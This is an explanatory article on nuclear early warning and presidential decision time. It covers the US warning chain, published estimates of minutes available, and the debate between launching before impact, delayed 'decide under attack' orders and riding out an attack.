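# Decision time and human control in nuclear early warning and automated engagement

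## How a missile warning reaches the person who decides

Nuclear early warning is the detection of a missile attack before the warheads land. It relies on satellites and radars that run around the clock, so that leaders can learn of an attack in time to protect their forces or fire back before those forces are destroyed. A land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) can arrive much sooner. During the flight, people have to establish whether the attack is real and choose a response. Their decision time is shorter than the flight because it runs only from the first usable assessment of the warning to the last moment when forces can still carry out an order.

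Warning systems have more than once reported attacks that did not exist, so nuclear policymakers have long worried about how much judgement people can exercise in the minutes available. Automation has increased that worry. Air and missile defences that fire within seconds raise a similar problem, mostly with conventional weapons.

The American procedure is by far the best documented. The National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified records, says that Soviet nuclear strategy remains largely undocumented.

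### From rocket plume to command post

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, command posts, links and procedures through which nuclear forces receive warnings and orders. In *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) count more than 250 components in the American system, which grew piece by piece over decades without a single overall design.

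Infrared sensors on the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System detect the plume of hot gas from a ballistic missile's burning engines almost at once. The satellites send their data to ground stations for processing. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* describes how the information then goes to three centres: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado Springs; Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Omaha, which runs US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

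Hayes (2026) obtained a 2011 STRATCOM instruction and analysed it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*. The instruction divides missile warning into three tasks. Detection means distinguishing a launch from the aurora, solar glare, radio interference and satellites already in orbit. Discrimination means using the object's heading and location to judge whether it threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. Notification means passing the result to the command centres. Most events go no further than discrimination. Hayes puts the typical volume at six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at Buckley, the Colorado base that processes the satellite data, and notes that hundreds may fly in a day in wartime.

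Once the engines burn out, little heat remains to detect, so large ground radars take over tracking. Radars at five sites, in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, bounce radio waves off the missile to measure its position and speed, and estimate where it came from and where it will land.

### Why two kinds of sensor

Dual phenomenology is the rule that both infrared satellites and radars should detect an attack before anyone reports it with high confidence. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, explains that the rule helps because a natural phenomenon that resembles a launch to one type of sensor is unlikely to resemble one to a sensor that works on a different physical principle. Sunlight reflected off a cloud can look like a plume in the infrared, but it produces no radar echo on a missile's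 path. Orbiting debris produces an echo but has no burning engine for an infrared satellite to detect. Two infrared satellites viewing the same plume from different angles help to fix its position, but the same phenomena can mislead both.

Radars report later than satellites, and Knight-Boyle points out that a president under time pressure might order a launch before the radar data arrive. Even when both types of sensor detect a missile, neither can tell whether its warhead is nuclear or conventional. Hypersonic glide vehicles, a newer type of weapon, can also change course after release, so the target of a confirmed launch may be unpredictable.

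A second sensor also does not help if the fault lies in the computers or links that carry the data. To catch such faults, the system has relied on people checking with other people. In the procedure Marsh describes, staff at NORAD telephoned the sensor sites to ask whether their displays showed the same launch. Other specialists compared the object with the catalogue of known satellites, looked up solar activity and asked for intelligence on planned tests. If a missile appeared on the screens at headquarters but not at the sensor site, the operators treated it as a malfunction and traced the fault.

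### Conferences, briefing and order

The assessment then moves up through a series of emergency calls, which had three levels during the Cold War. A duty officer at any of four command posts could open a missile display conference when a possible threat appeared. This happened many times a year, often because of events unrelated to an attack. If the sensor sites confirmed the data, the commander of NORAD convened a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began precautions such as preparing bombers for take-off. The commander also had to state a level of confidence, and "high" required confirmation by more than one type of sensor. High confidence led to a missile attack conference, the only level that included the president, which nobody had ever called when Marsh wrote.

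The names have since changed, and the 2011 instruction refers to National Event and National Threat conferences, but the process still moves from junior to senior people. Robert Kehler, a former commander of STRATCOM, described it to Knight-Boyle as a graduated process that works from the bottom up. But in a massive surprise attack, which would leave the least time, the officer in charge at the Pentagon centre or the STRATCOM commander would probably bring the president in immediately. The president may then join the call before the lower levels have filtered the warning.

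The emergency conference becomes a formal nuclear decision conference once the president wants to discuss strike options. The STRATCOM commander would probably brief the president. A military aide who accompanies the president everywhere carries the "football", a briefcase containing communications equipment and a book of preplanned options. Only the president has the authority to order a nuclear strike. Advisers may be out of reach, and the president need not consult them or follow their advice. The president may also decide to do nothing until the supposed attack has landed.

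To give an order, the president proves his identity by reading out a code from a card. The command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of reportedly about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Launch crews compare the message with codes from their own safes. ICBMs are organised in squadrons of 50, each with five crews of two officers, and two crews can launch the missiles by turning their keys, even if the other three refuse. Neither ICBMs nor SLBMs can be recalled after launch.

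Knight-Boyle notes that these crews would have effectively no context for the order. They can check that it is genuine but cannot check the warning behind it, so any doubt about the attack has to come from the warning staff, the senior commanders or the president. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* says the protocol allows enough time, on paper, for every step from detection to transmission. It also calls the protocol's concentrated authority and emphasis on speed a serious liability, because they could let a president push through a badly misguided or illegal order.

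### Four ways to respond

A leader who receives a warning can choose among four responses, one of them so far only a proposal.

- Launch on warning: fire before any warhead lands, on the report of one kind of sensor.
- Launch under attack: fire before any warhead lands, but only after two kinds of sensor have confirmed the attack.
- Decide under attack: make the decision at once, but order a response that forces carry out later.
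- Ride-out: absorb the attack and retaliate with the forces that survive.

James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who commanded NORAD, proposes a policy called "decide under attack" in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019). Submarines, bombers and any surviving ICBMs would wait a few hours before carrying out the president's launch order. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, but it would stand if the attack was real and killed the president.

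Authors use "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" loosely, so readers have to check each time what they mean. During the Cold War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead. Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and ICBMs, reserved "launch under attack" for a launch that waited for confirmation. The National Security Archive uses the same term for a 1958 scenario in which bombs are already falling on Britain and the United States. Marsh found that one pair of authors used "launch on warning" to mean firing whenever a threat could not be ruled out, a far more dangerous policy than any the Joint Chiefs had defined. More recently, Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, uses "launch on warning" for a state of readiness in which the weapons can be fired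 as soon as a threat appears, whether or not anyone intends to fire them.

The United States built the option to launch before impact to deter attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, Cold War doctrine held that Soviet leaders had to expect retaliation even after a massive attack with little warning. No rule obliges a president to use the option.

### The two errors

A warning can be true or false, and a leader can launch or hold back, which gives four possible outcomes. Winnefeld counts two of them as disasters: launching on a false warning and failing to respond to a real attack.

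With sensors of a given quality, reducing one of these errors increases the other. Readings during an attack partly overlap with readings during a quiet night with odd sunlight, so somebody has to set a threshold above which a reading counts as an attack. A higher threshold screens out more false alarms, but also more faint or partial signs of a real attack.

The choice between one kind of sensor and two works the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on a given occasion each kind has a 1 in 1,000 chance of indicating an attack that is not happening and a 1 in 100 chance of missing a real one. Suppose also that the two kinds fail independently.

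| Rule for reporting an attack | Chance of a false report | Chance of missing a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of sensor, used alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Two kinds, either one is enough | about 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two kinds, both must agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 2 in 100 |

The last two rows use the same sensors, but requiring both to agree cuts false reports about two-thousandfold and makes misses about two hundred times as likely. These figures assume that the sensors' errors are independent, which is why designers want sensors that rely on different physical principles. A software fault that corrupts both reports would undo most of the reduction in false reports. Better sensors or more observation time can reduce both false reports and misses.

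A large attack would be hard for the whole network to miss. A failure to respond would more realistically result from delay, because confirmation came too late or the president hesitated. Winnefeld, who observed many exercises, thought a president would very likely be uncertain in the vital minutes.

The United States uses both settings of the threshold. For missiles aimed at forces in a region abroad, where flight times are short, commanders have adopted what the 2011 instruction calls "assured" warning, which means they want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. A false report there may send troops to shelter unnecessarily. For an attack on North America, the same instruction requires unambiguous information, but it also states that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Hayes considers the insistence on unambiguous data often misleading, if not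 delusional, given how information degrades in practice.

### Negative and positive control

Control of the weapons themselves involves a similar tension. Negative control means that nobody can use a nuclear weapon without authority, which is ensured by locks, codes and the need for several people to act together. Positive control means that the weapons will work whenever the president orders their use, even during an attack. Cortino and Murphy give the official shorthand for the two as "always/never". The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes how the military measures the "always" half, with tests that estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and complete every action needed to commit a weapon.

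Marsh argues that strengthening either positive or negative control weakens the other. More locks and signatures make an unauthorised launch less likely, but they also make an authorised one more likely to fail. Weak positive control therefore raises the risk that a real attack will go unanswered. Negative control does little to prevent a strike in response to a false warning, because a president who believes the warning can give a valid order, and the locks will open as designed. Protection against that error has to come from the warning chain and the judgement of the people in it.

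### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human role refer to the engagement loop, the cycle of detecting, identifying and choosing a target, then firing at it. With a human in the loop, the system fires only if a person approves. With a human on the loop, it fires unless a person stops it. With humans out of the loop, it fires and nobody can intervene.

The American nuclear chain keeps humans in the loop by these definitions. Marsh stresses that people evaluated the data at every step and that the computers handling warnings were separate from those controlling launches, so a false display could not cause a launch by itself. But the definitions require only human approval. A president who has had no time to question the evidence meets them as fully as one who has questioned it, and so do launch officers who never see it.

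### Which states can launch on a warning

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, but public evidence points to only three that have both early warning systems and forces that are ready, or becoming ready, to launch on a warning.

The United States has kept weapons ready to launch within minutes since the Cold War. Its stated policy is not to rely on launching them that quickly, and Dumbacher notes that the Biden administration confirmed this in 2022. Russia and the United States each operate a vast network of ground, space and airborne nodes under a single decision-maker, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025). The National Security Archive considers President Vladimir Putin's remarks in October 2018 strong evidence that Russia has a posture of counter-strike on warning.

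China is the newcomer to launch on warning, and the assessments of its progress are American. In November 2025 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US Defense Department, reported that China had already developed the infrastructure and command structures for launch on warning. The department's annual report on Chinese military power repeated in December that China was moving toward that posture. It is less clear how much of the Chinese force has made the change, but most of it had not as of 2023. China has benefited from starting late. Saltini and colleagues describe its system as simpler, with no Cold War hardware to retrofit.

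## How many minutes are left to decide

Published estimates of a president's decision time during a Russian ICBM attack on the United States range from about two to 20 minutes. All of them put the missiles' flight time at about half an hour. They differ mostly because authors start and stop the clock at different points.

The deadline applies only to deciding whether to launch the ICBMs before they are hit. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) point out that submarines on patrol are very hard to find and bombers can take off, but ICBMs can leave their silos only by being fired.

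### Marsh's timetable

Marsh drew up her timetable to estimate how likely an accidental nuclear war was. It lists each step separately, so a reader can change one and see how the rest change. Her two main cases are an ICBM that flies for 30 minutes and a submarine-launched missile that flies for about 12. In *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert*, Lewis (2007) quotes a passage in which Bruce Blair, a former ICBM launch officer who became a disarmament specialist at Princeton, gave the same range of 12 to 30 minutes.

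In Marsh's account, a satellite flags a possible launch within 30 seconds, and a report with the launch point and direction follows a minute and a half later. Evaluating whether the launch is a threat takes another half minute. Data from a second kind of sensor then takes three to seven minutes to arrive, depending on the missile's path and which radar detects it. NORAD's commander needs about 30 seconds to state a level of confidence.

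Time must also be left to carry out the order. Marsh allows three minutes to encrypt, transmit and check the order and operate the missiles, if no equipment fails and nobody hesitates. She thinks six minutes is more realistic, because crews who had only ever drilled would have to get over their shock and disbelief at a real order.

| Step | Minutes taken | Left of a 30-minute ICBM flight | Left of a 12-minute SLBM flight |
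|---|---|---|---|
| First detection | 2 | 28 | 10 |
| Evaluation | 0.5 | 27.5 | 9.5 |
| Second kind of sensor | 3 to 7 | 20.5 to 24.5 | 2.5 to 6.5 |
| NORAD's assessment | 0.5 | 20 to 24 | 2 to 6 |
| President's time, if a launch takes 3 minutes | 3 | 17 to 21 | 0 to 3 |
| President's time, if a launch takes 6 minutes | 6 | 14 to 18 | 0 |

(The thesis's own summary table has higher ICBM figures for the second sensor and the assessment. They do not follow from her steps, but her final figures do.)

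The launch procedure takes 9 to 13 minutes with the faster launch and 12 to 16 with the slower one, not counting the president's own thinking. An ICBM's flight lasts longer than that, but a submarine-launched missile's flight takes about as long as the procedure, so a delay of two or three minutes can use up all the time left to decide.

The ICBM figures are also based on an attack by ICBMs alone. In a combined attack, submarine missiles could destroy many of the sensors and command posts before the ICBMs arrived. Marsh assumed that communications would work until impact, but she also estimated that a high-altitude nuclear explosion could disrupt radio links as early as about seven minutes after a submarine launch.

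### What the emergency conferences take off

The table leaves out the emergency calls described earlier. In theory they take only about half a minute of the president's time, because the missile display and threat assessment conferences can take place while the staff wait for the radars. This leaves 20.5 minutes in the fastest ICBM case. For the slowest, Marsh gives 17.5 minutes with a three-minute launch and 13.5 with a six-minute one. Those two figures differ by four minutes, but the launch times differ by only three; 16.5 and 13.5 would fit the rest of her arithmetic.

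These figures hold only if each conference call lasts a minute or two. Officers without radar confirmation would probably want to talk for longer, and once the wait for the radars is over, any extra talking reduces the president's time to decide. Against a submarine missile, the calls leave the president at most 2.5 minutes, and Marsh thought that each call might have to be cut to 30 seconds.

Rehearsals suggest that it is harder than this to keep the calls short. On 6 October 1977, Jimmy Carter became the first president to take part in a simulated missile attack conference, in a series of exercises code-named Ivory Item. According to the National Security Archive (2024), the planners chose an ICBM attack because it "would give time for dialogue". More than 20 people were on the line, and Carter did not know who most of them were. He also found the handbook of retaliatory options too complicated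 and wanted a shorter checklist. Defense Secretary Harold Brown (1977) later told him that there were few options for responding to a surprise attack because time and information would be limited.

The script for the exercise gives a rough check on Marsh. General George Brown (1977), chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent the defense secretary a version, *Exercise IVORY ITEM Scenario*, in which the secure call begins three and a half minutes after the Soviet launch. Much of the text is still secret, but the timings show open discussion with the president under way by about 10 minutes 45 seconds. In Marsh's fastest case, the president is deliberating about four minutes earlier. The exercise also used the easy scenario. A report on a rehearsal that June, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise IVORY ITEM* (1977), warned that news of submarine launches would "drastically reduce available decision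 time".

### Why later estimates are shorter

Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, set out a minute-by-minute sequence that can be laid beside Marsh's. It runs from the moment of the Russian launch:

- Minute 1: an infrared satellite detects the plume.
- Minute 4: the warning teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence in an attack.
- Minutes 4 to 9: staff reach the president and whichever advisers they can find.
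- Minutes 9 to 10: STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat and the options.
- Minutes 10 to 17: the president deliberates.
- Minutes 17 to 22: the Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends the order, and crews authenticate it and unlock the missiles.
- Minutes 22 to 27: the ICBMs leave their silos in a preprogrammed salvo.
- Minutes 27 to 30: the first Russian warheads land.

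Blair gives the president seven minutes to decide, 14 fewer than the 21 in Marsh's most favourable case. Four of those 14 minutes are lost at the start, because Blair has the president begin deliberating at minute 10 instead of minute 6. The other ten are lost at the end. Blair allows two more minutes than Marsh for the order and five for launching the salvo, and subtracts another three because the first warheads may land at minute 27. Marsh has no separate entry for the salvo, although any missile still in its silo when the warheads arrive has not escaped the attack.

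Seven minutes is the better estimate for a surprise attack, because the 1977 script supports Blair's later start and the missiles need time to get away. The time needed to carry out an order is less certain. The Congressional Research Service (2024) quotes Blair elsewhere as saying that the war room would act within "a minute or so" and that the land-based missiles would fire in two minutes. That is closer to Marsh's three-minute minimum than to the five minutes in his timeline.

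Marsh and Blair also disagree about when radars would detect an ICBM. Marsh estimates 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch, while Blair estimates 10 to 15. On Blair's timing, the president starts deliberating with only satellite data. A president who waited for radar confirmation would then have two to seven minutes left to decide.

That range includes some of the lowest estimates. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, subtracts the time needed to establish that the attack is real and the time needed to launch, which leaves the president "at best 2-3 minutes". Keating (2025), in *When it comes to nukes and AI*, a Vox article, also gives two or three minutes, counted after the attack has been confirmed and the president briefed. The journalist Annie Jacobsen's widely repeated figure of six minutes, quoted in New Politics, is counted from the briefing.

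The higher estimates count from an earlier point. In an article in The Japan Times (2017), Blair puts the president's time at 10 minutes at most. The scenario there opens with an officer rushing to wake the commander in chief. The Nuclear Threat Initiative quotes an estimate of at most 12 minutes. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) gives "potentially less than 20 minutes" from the detection of a launch. None of these sources gives the starting point to the minute, so the matches below are based on their wording.

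| Estimate of decision time | Likely start of the clock | Minutes from there to Blair's deadline at minute 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 20 minutes (Higgins) | A satellite detects the launch | 16 |
| At most 12 (Nuclear Threat Initiative) or 10 (Blair in The Japan Times) | Staff reach the president | 8 to 13 |
| 6 (Jacobsen) | The briefing | 7 or 8 |
| 2 or 3 (Lewis, Keating) | The attack is confirmed | 2 to 7 |

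So most of these numbers can apply to the same attack. A president might know of the warning for ten minutes, have seven of them to weigh the options, and have both kinds of evidence for only the last two.

### Missiles that shorten the sum

A ballistic missile can fly a flatter path than usual, called a depressed trajectory, to arrive sooner. Over short distances, where the Earth's curvature matters little, and ignoring air resistance and the time the engines burn, the flight time is roughly

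T = √(2R tan θ / g)

where R is the distance, θ is the launch angle and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A launch at 45 degrees carries the missile farthest for a given speed. Lowering the angle to 20 degrees cuts the flight time by about 40 percent, but the missile must then leave about 25 percent faster to cover the same distance. It also spends longer in thick air, which heats the warhead and reduces its accuracy.

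Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated these effects for American and former Soviet submarine missiles. They found that the missiles could attack bomber bases from up to about 2,000 km away, in a time comparable to what bombers need to escape and ICBMs need to launch. Besides shortening the flight, the flatter path leaves less time to decide because it delays confirmation of the attack. Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a low missile for longer, and Marsh expected the second detection to come later.

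The CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) judged that Soviet submarine missiles were unlikely to be used this way. The agency thought that Soviet commanders might instead move a few submarines closer to their targets and fire on standard trajectories, which would save less time. Even that could exclude the president from the decision. Marsh's 12-minute case has the submarine about 1,000 miles offshore, and when she moved it to 500 miles, no decision time remained.

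Cruise missiles fly low under engine power and are much slower than ballistic missiles, but Blair thought that stealthy ones fired from submarines near the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected, leaving leaders no time to decide before impact. The United States had some ability to detect such missiles with a system called JLENS, but suspended the programme in 2015.

In *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, Tracy and Wright (2020) used a computer model to test the common claim that hypersonic glide vehicles are fast enough to beat early warning. Over intercontinental distances, the gliders were slower than comparable ballistic missiles on depressed trajectories, and existing infrared satellites could detect them for most of the flight.

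Hypersonic gliders mainly affect the wait for radar confirmation. An ICBM climbs to about 1,000 km, where a ground radar with a clear horizon can in principle see it from some 3,700 km away. The same radar could see a vehicle gliding at 40 km from only about 700 km. At five kilometres a second, the glider covers that distance in less than two and a half minutes, so radar confirmation might come too late to inform a launch decision. Chambers and colleagues expected both gliders and advanced cruise missiles to shorten the time to respond, and wrote in 2019 that systems able to detect and track them were many years away.

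### Shorter distances

A missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, but one launched from closer range leaves less time to decide. In 1983, when the United States was about to place medium-range missiles in Western Europe, Anatoly Alexandrov, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, complained that they would leave only five to seven minutes to avert a war. He threatened automatic retaliation in response.

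India and Pakistan have faced each other across similar distances since they became nuclear powers. Islamabad and New Delhi are about 690 km apart. By the formula above, a missile fired at 45 degrees would cross that distance in a little over six minutes, and engine burn time might add another minute. Targets 2,000 km away, in the far south of India, would have about 12 minutes, allowing for the Earth's curvature.

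Marsh's steps take at least nine minutes, even with no time for the leader to think, which is longer than the flight between the capitals. Dropping the second sensor would cut them to six minutes, still almost the whole flight. Neither country is among the three that appear able to launch on warning, and better satellites alone would not change that for strikes between the capitals.

The distances in Korea are shorter still. By the same formula, a missile from Pyongyang would take about three and a half minutes to reach Seoul, about 195 km away, and five and a half to reach Busan, about 520 km away. South Korea has no nuclear weapons to launch, so these minutes matter mainly for sending people to shelter and for missile defence. The short flight times help explain why the United States prefers fast, "assured" warning in such regions.

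### What faster processing can gain

Computers can shorten only some of these steps. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) lists several jobs that artificial intelligence might do in early warning, including combining satellite, radar and intelligence data, filtering out false tracks and comparing a plume with those of known missiles. In Marsh's timetable, work of this kind takes at most three minutes: two up to the first full report and half a minute each for evaluation and assessment. Part of that time is spent waiting, because a missile has to burn for a while before its heading is clear.

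If software eliminated the three minutes between detection and the first statement of confidence in Blair's sequence, the president could start deliberating at minute 7 instead of minute 10 and would have more than 40 percent more time to decide. But radar still couldn't detect the missiles until they rose above its horizon, at minute 10 to 15. The president would have only satellite data during the three extra minutes, and would still have two to seven minutes left after radar confirmed the attack. Shortening the wait for confirmation would require radars in better positions or satellites that can follow a missile after its engines stop.

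Improving how the people in the chain work may free up more time than improving the computers. Blair allows up to five minutes just to get the president and advisers on the line. Chambers and colleagues recommend training senior advisers for these calls, keeping the conference lines connected and adding a visual display to the spoken briefing. They also recommend watching more closely for signs that an adversary is preparing to use nuclear weapons, so that officials can start work before any missile is launched. That could add hours, but only if the attack gave such signs. They found that the habit of watching for them had faded since the Cold War.

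Higgins thinks AI could give leaders more time to decide, but also warns that states may rush to automate and speed up their responses. Those states would then use the minutes saved to fire sooner instead of taking longer to decide.

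## Launch before the warheads land, or wait: the two positions

A president might have only about seven minutes to deliberate in a surprise ICBM attack, because the United States wants to be able to fire its own ICBMs before the attack destroys them. Without that aim, the president could wait to see whether any warheads land. Defenders of current policy want to keep the option of launching before impact, though they doubt a president would ever need it. Critics want presidents to wait, and have proposed several ways to make waiting safe.

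### The case for keeping the option

Missile silos cannot move, and adversaries know where they are. In the 1970s, American planners feared that the Soviet Union could destroy the Minuteman ICBMs and the command posts in one surprise attack and leave the United States unable to retaliate. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) traces the launch-under-attack posture to this fear and dates it to 1979. Submarine-launched missiles became part of that posture in the 1980s.

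If the United States has the option to launch before the warheads land, an attacker cannot count on weakening the retaliation by striking first, because the ICBMs may have left their silos by the time its warheads arrive. The United States does not have to promise a prompt launch, since a cautious attacker must plan for the possibility.

Chambers and colleagues defend prompt use more broadly. They describe three situations in which a president might benefit from it: restoring deterrence after an enemy's nuclear strike, destroying enemy weapons before they are used, and using American weapons before an attack destroys them or cuts off command. The president might have hours or days in some cases and minutes in others. The House of Representatives originally wanted a study of reducing the role of launch under attack, but a compromise with the Senate broadened it to decision time in general.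 The team advised against abandoning prompt use because both adversaries and allies would notice that the option was gone.

Officials stress that having the option to launch before warheads land does not oblige them to use it. In the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration confirmed that it did not rely on a quick launch and rejected critics' description of ICBMs as on "hair trigger" alert. It said that American forces could withstand an initial attack and that it expected to have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios.

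Peter Huessy, a defence consultant who supports the ICBM force, goes further in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*. He argues that a president would almost certainly ride out anything short of a massive attack, and that former senior nuclear commanders expected to ride out even that. He thinks deterrence comes from the certainty of retaliation, however long it takes: "our forces are postured so we can always wait". He cites Robert Bell, a Clinton administration official who said in 1999 that the United States had never had a launch-on-warning strategy. Bell's statement is consistent with Falcone and colleagues' date of 1979, because they mean that the military prepared the option, while Bell denied that the government had committed itself to using it.

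Huessy also relies on the safety record. He cites an October 1980 Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, which found that no false alarm had ever led to a missile attack conference, the level of emergency call that included the president. He writes that in nearly 40 years of seminars since then, he has met nobody who knew of a president being asked on such a call to consider using nuclear weapons.

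Even if the forces can always wait, the option to launch before the warheads land could save up to 400 ICBMs, each with one warhead, in a real attack. Before an attack, it adds to the attacker's doubts. Defenders of the option think it is worth having because the safeguards keep its risks low, but critics dispute that the risks are low.

### The case for waiting

Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, argues that launch under attack is unnecessary for both the United States and Russia because a large part of each country's force could survive even a massive attack and still devastate the attacker. He wants all nuclear-armed states to rule out using nuclear weapons until they have confirmed a nuclear explosion on their soil.

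A simple calculation shows why critics find the bargain a bad one. Let p be the probability that a warning is true, G the benefit of firing the ICBMs before a real attack destroys them, and C the cost of firing them at a country that has not attacked. Launching immediately is better than waiting only if

pG > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + G)

If C is 1,000 times as large as G, the president has to be more than 99.9 percent sure that the attack is real to justify launching. The ratio is invented, but a large one is plausible because C includes starting a nuclear war by mistake, while G is only the difference between a devastating retaliation and a somewhat larger one.

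Defenders of the option can reply that G leaves out its main benefit, which is to discourage an attack before there is any warning. Suppose that keeping the option lowers the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by a and raises the yearly chance of a mistaken launch by b. If the two wars would be about equally bad, the option is worth keeping when a is greater than b. Nobody can observe a directly, because it concerns attacks that did not happen. The dispute over safeguards is largely about the size of b.

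### What a leader would order

Under the present option, the president chooses a plan and orders an immediate launch. "Decide under attack" would also let a president who is unsure send the delayed order described earlier. In Winnefeld's version, the bombers would take off immediately so that an attack could not destroy them on the ground, but no weapons would be fired for a few hours. If the attack proved real, a president who was still alive and in contact could also change the response instead of letting it go ahead as ordered.

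If a report of a Russian ICBM attack were false, commanders would know within about half an hour, when no warheads landed. With a three-hour delay, they would then have two and a half hours to get the cancellation to every crew.

The proposal gives the president only a little more time for the initial decision. A delayed order frees the five minutes that Blair sets aside for firing the ICBMs before impact, so the president could deliberate for about 12 minutes instead of seven. The larger gain is the several hours in which a mistake could be corrected.

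Winnefeld would keep the immediate launch for a president who is certain, but Falcone and colleagues would replace it with the delayed response. They would also change the proposal to let the president choose which forces to ready. The president might keep the bombers on the ground, for example, to avoid alarming an adversary if the warning is false, although a real attack could then destroy them.

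Under a ride-out policy, the president would not order a launch during the warning period. Bombers could still disperse and leaders could move to safety. After impact, surviving leaders would assess the damage, establish who had attacked and then choose a response.

Retiring the ICBMs would have a similar effect. With no missiles in silos to save, the president could wait or give a delayed order to the submarines and bombers.

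De-alerting would require crews to physically alter the weapons long before any warning, such as by putting heavy barriers over silo lids, removing batteries or guidance parts, or storing warheads away from their missiles. One proposed category of de-alerted weapons would need 24 hours to return to readiness. A president who received a warning could order crews to start restoring these weapons but could not launch them before impact.

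| Policy | Order during the warning | Time it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Launch under attack | Fire now | None |
| Decide under attack | Fire in a few hours unless cancelled | About 5 minutes to decide, a few hours to cancel |
| Ride-out | Protect leaders and forces, no launch | Hours or days |
| No ICBMs | Wait, or give a delayed order | Same as ride-out or decide under attack |
| De-alerting | Begin restoring the weapons | Up to 24 hours in one proposal |

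### If the leader or the links are lost

Under a ride-out policy, someone with launch authority must survive and have a working link to the forces. Winnefeld thinks it would be very difficult to get a usable order from a successor if the president died before acting. An attacker who believed this might be tempted to strike Washington first. A decide-under-attack policy addresses the problem by having the order sent before the warheads land.

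A delayed order works less well against a missile fired from a nearby submarine. In Marsh's 12-minute case, the president has at most three minutes to decide, and the order still takes time to send. If the missile is aimed at Washington, the president may die before giving any order. Launch under attack fails in this case too, so the remedy has to be a command system that still works if the president is killed.

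The delayed order also creates the risk that a cancellation might not get through. Winnefeld considers this extremely unlikely because it would take a false warning, a presidential order based on it, and then either the collapse of the entire command system in peacetime or the sudden incapacity of a president with no successor at hand. He treats these as separate events, but one enemy could cause several of them. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might feed a convincing false signal into several warning systems, wait for the order, and then disrupt communications. They answer that no warheads would have landed, so other ways of reaching the crews would still work, and there would be hours to try them.

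Under the earlier formula, the case for a delayed order depends heavily on how reliably it can be cancelled. If r is the chance that cancellation fails, the expected harm from a delayed order on a false warning is rC instead of C. With C still 1,000 times G, and r at 1 in 1,000, the president has to be just over 50 percent sure of the attack to prefer a delayed order to doing nothing. Presidents would presumably then give such orders more readily. If they gave ten times as many on false warnings, the risk of a mistaken strike would fall a hundredfold instead of a thousandfold, which would still be a large improvement if r is that small.

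Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt the proposal because of problems with deterrence and with reassuring allies. An enemy might hope to block a response that is hours away, and allies might worry that it could. Falcone and colleagues argue that the delay could strengthen deterrence against an enemy that combines a real strike with a cyberattack on the warning system, hoping that a confused president would do nothing. That plan is less attractive if the president can order retaliation without being certain that the strike is real.

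### If the silos are lost

Supporters of a delayed response disagree about how many ICBMs would survive a first strike. Winnefeld accepts that the strike would probably destroy them. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds survive.

If each warhead has the same independent chance k of destroying a silo, and the attacker aims n warheads at each one, the number of survivors is

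S = 400 × (1 − k)ⁿ

| Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Silos left after one warhead each | Silos left after two warheads each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 200 | 100 |
| 70 percent | 120 | 36 |
| 90 percent | 40 | 4 |

If an attacker sent two warheads at each silo, 200 silos would survive only if each warhead had about a 70 percent chance of failing. It is therefore plausible that hundreds of silos would survive only if the attacker's weapons perform poorly or it sends no more than about one to each silo.

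An attacker might have to economise in that way. It would need 890 warheads to aim two at each of the 400 silos and 45 launch control centres. Kimball put each side's deployed strategic warheads at about 1,400 in 2019, so Russia would use nearly two thirds of its warheads on the ICBM fields. Falcone and colleagues also cite an analysis which found that the United States would have more warheads per target after such a strike than before it, because many Russian silos would be empty and no longer worth hitting.

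Even if every silo were lost, the United States would keep most of its warheads. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) puts the number of warheads the country can deliver promptly at about 1,800, and the 400 on ICBMs are less than a quarter of that. But the total includes weapons at air bases and on submarines in port, which a surprise attack could also hit. The response would then depend mainly on the submarines already at sea.

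### Whether submarines alone deter

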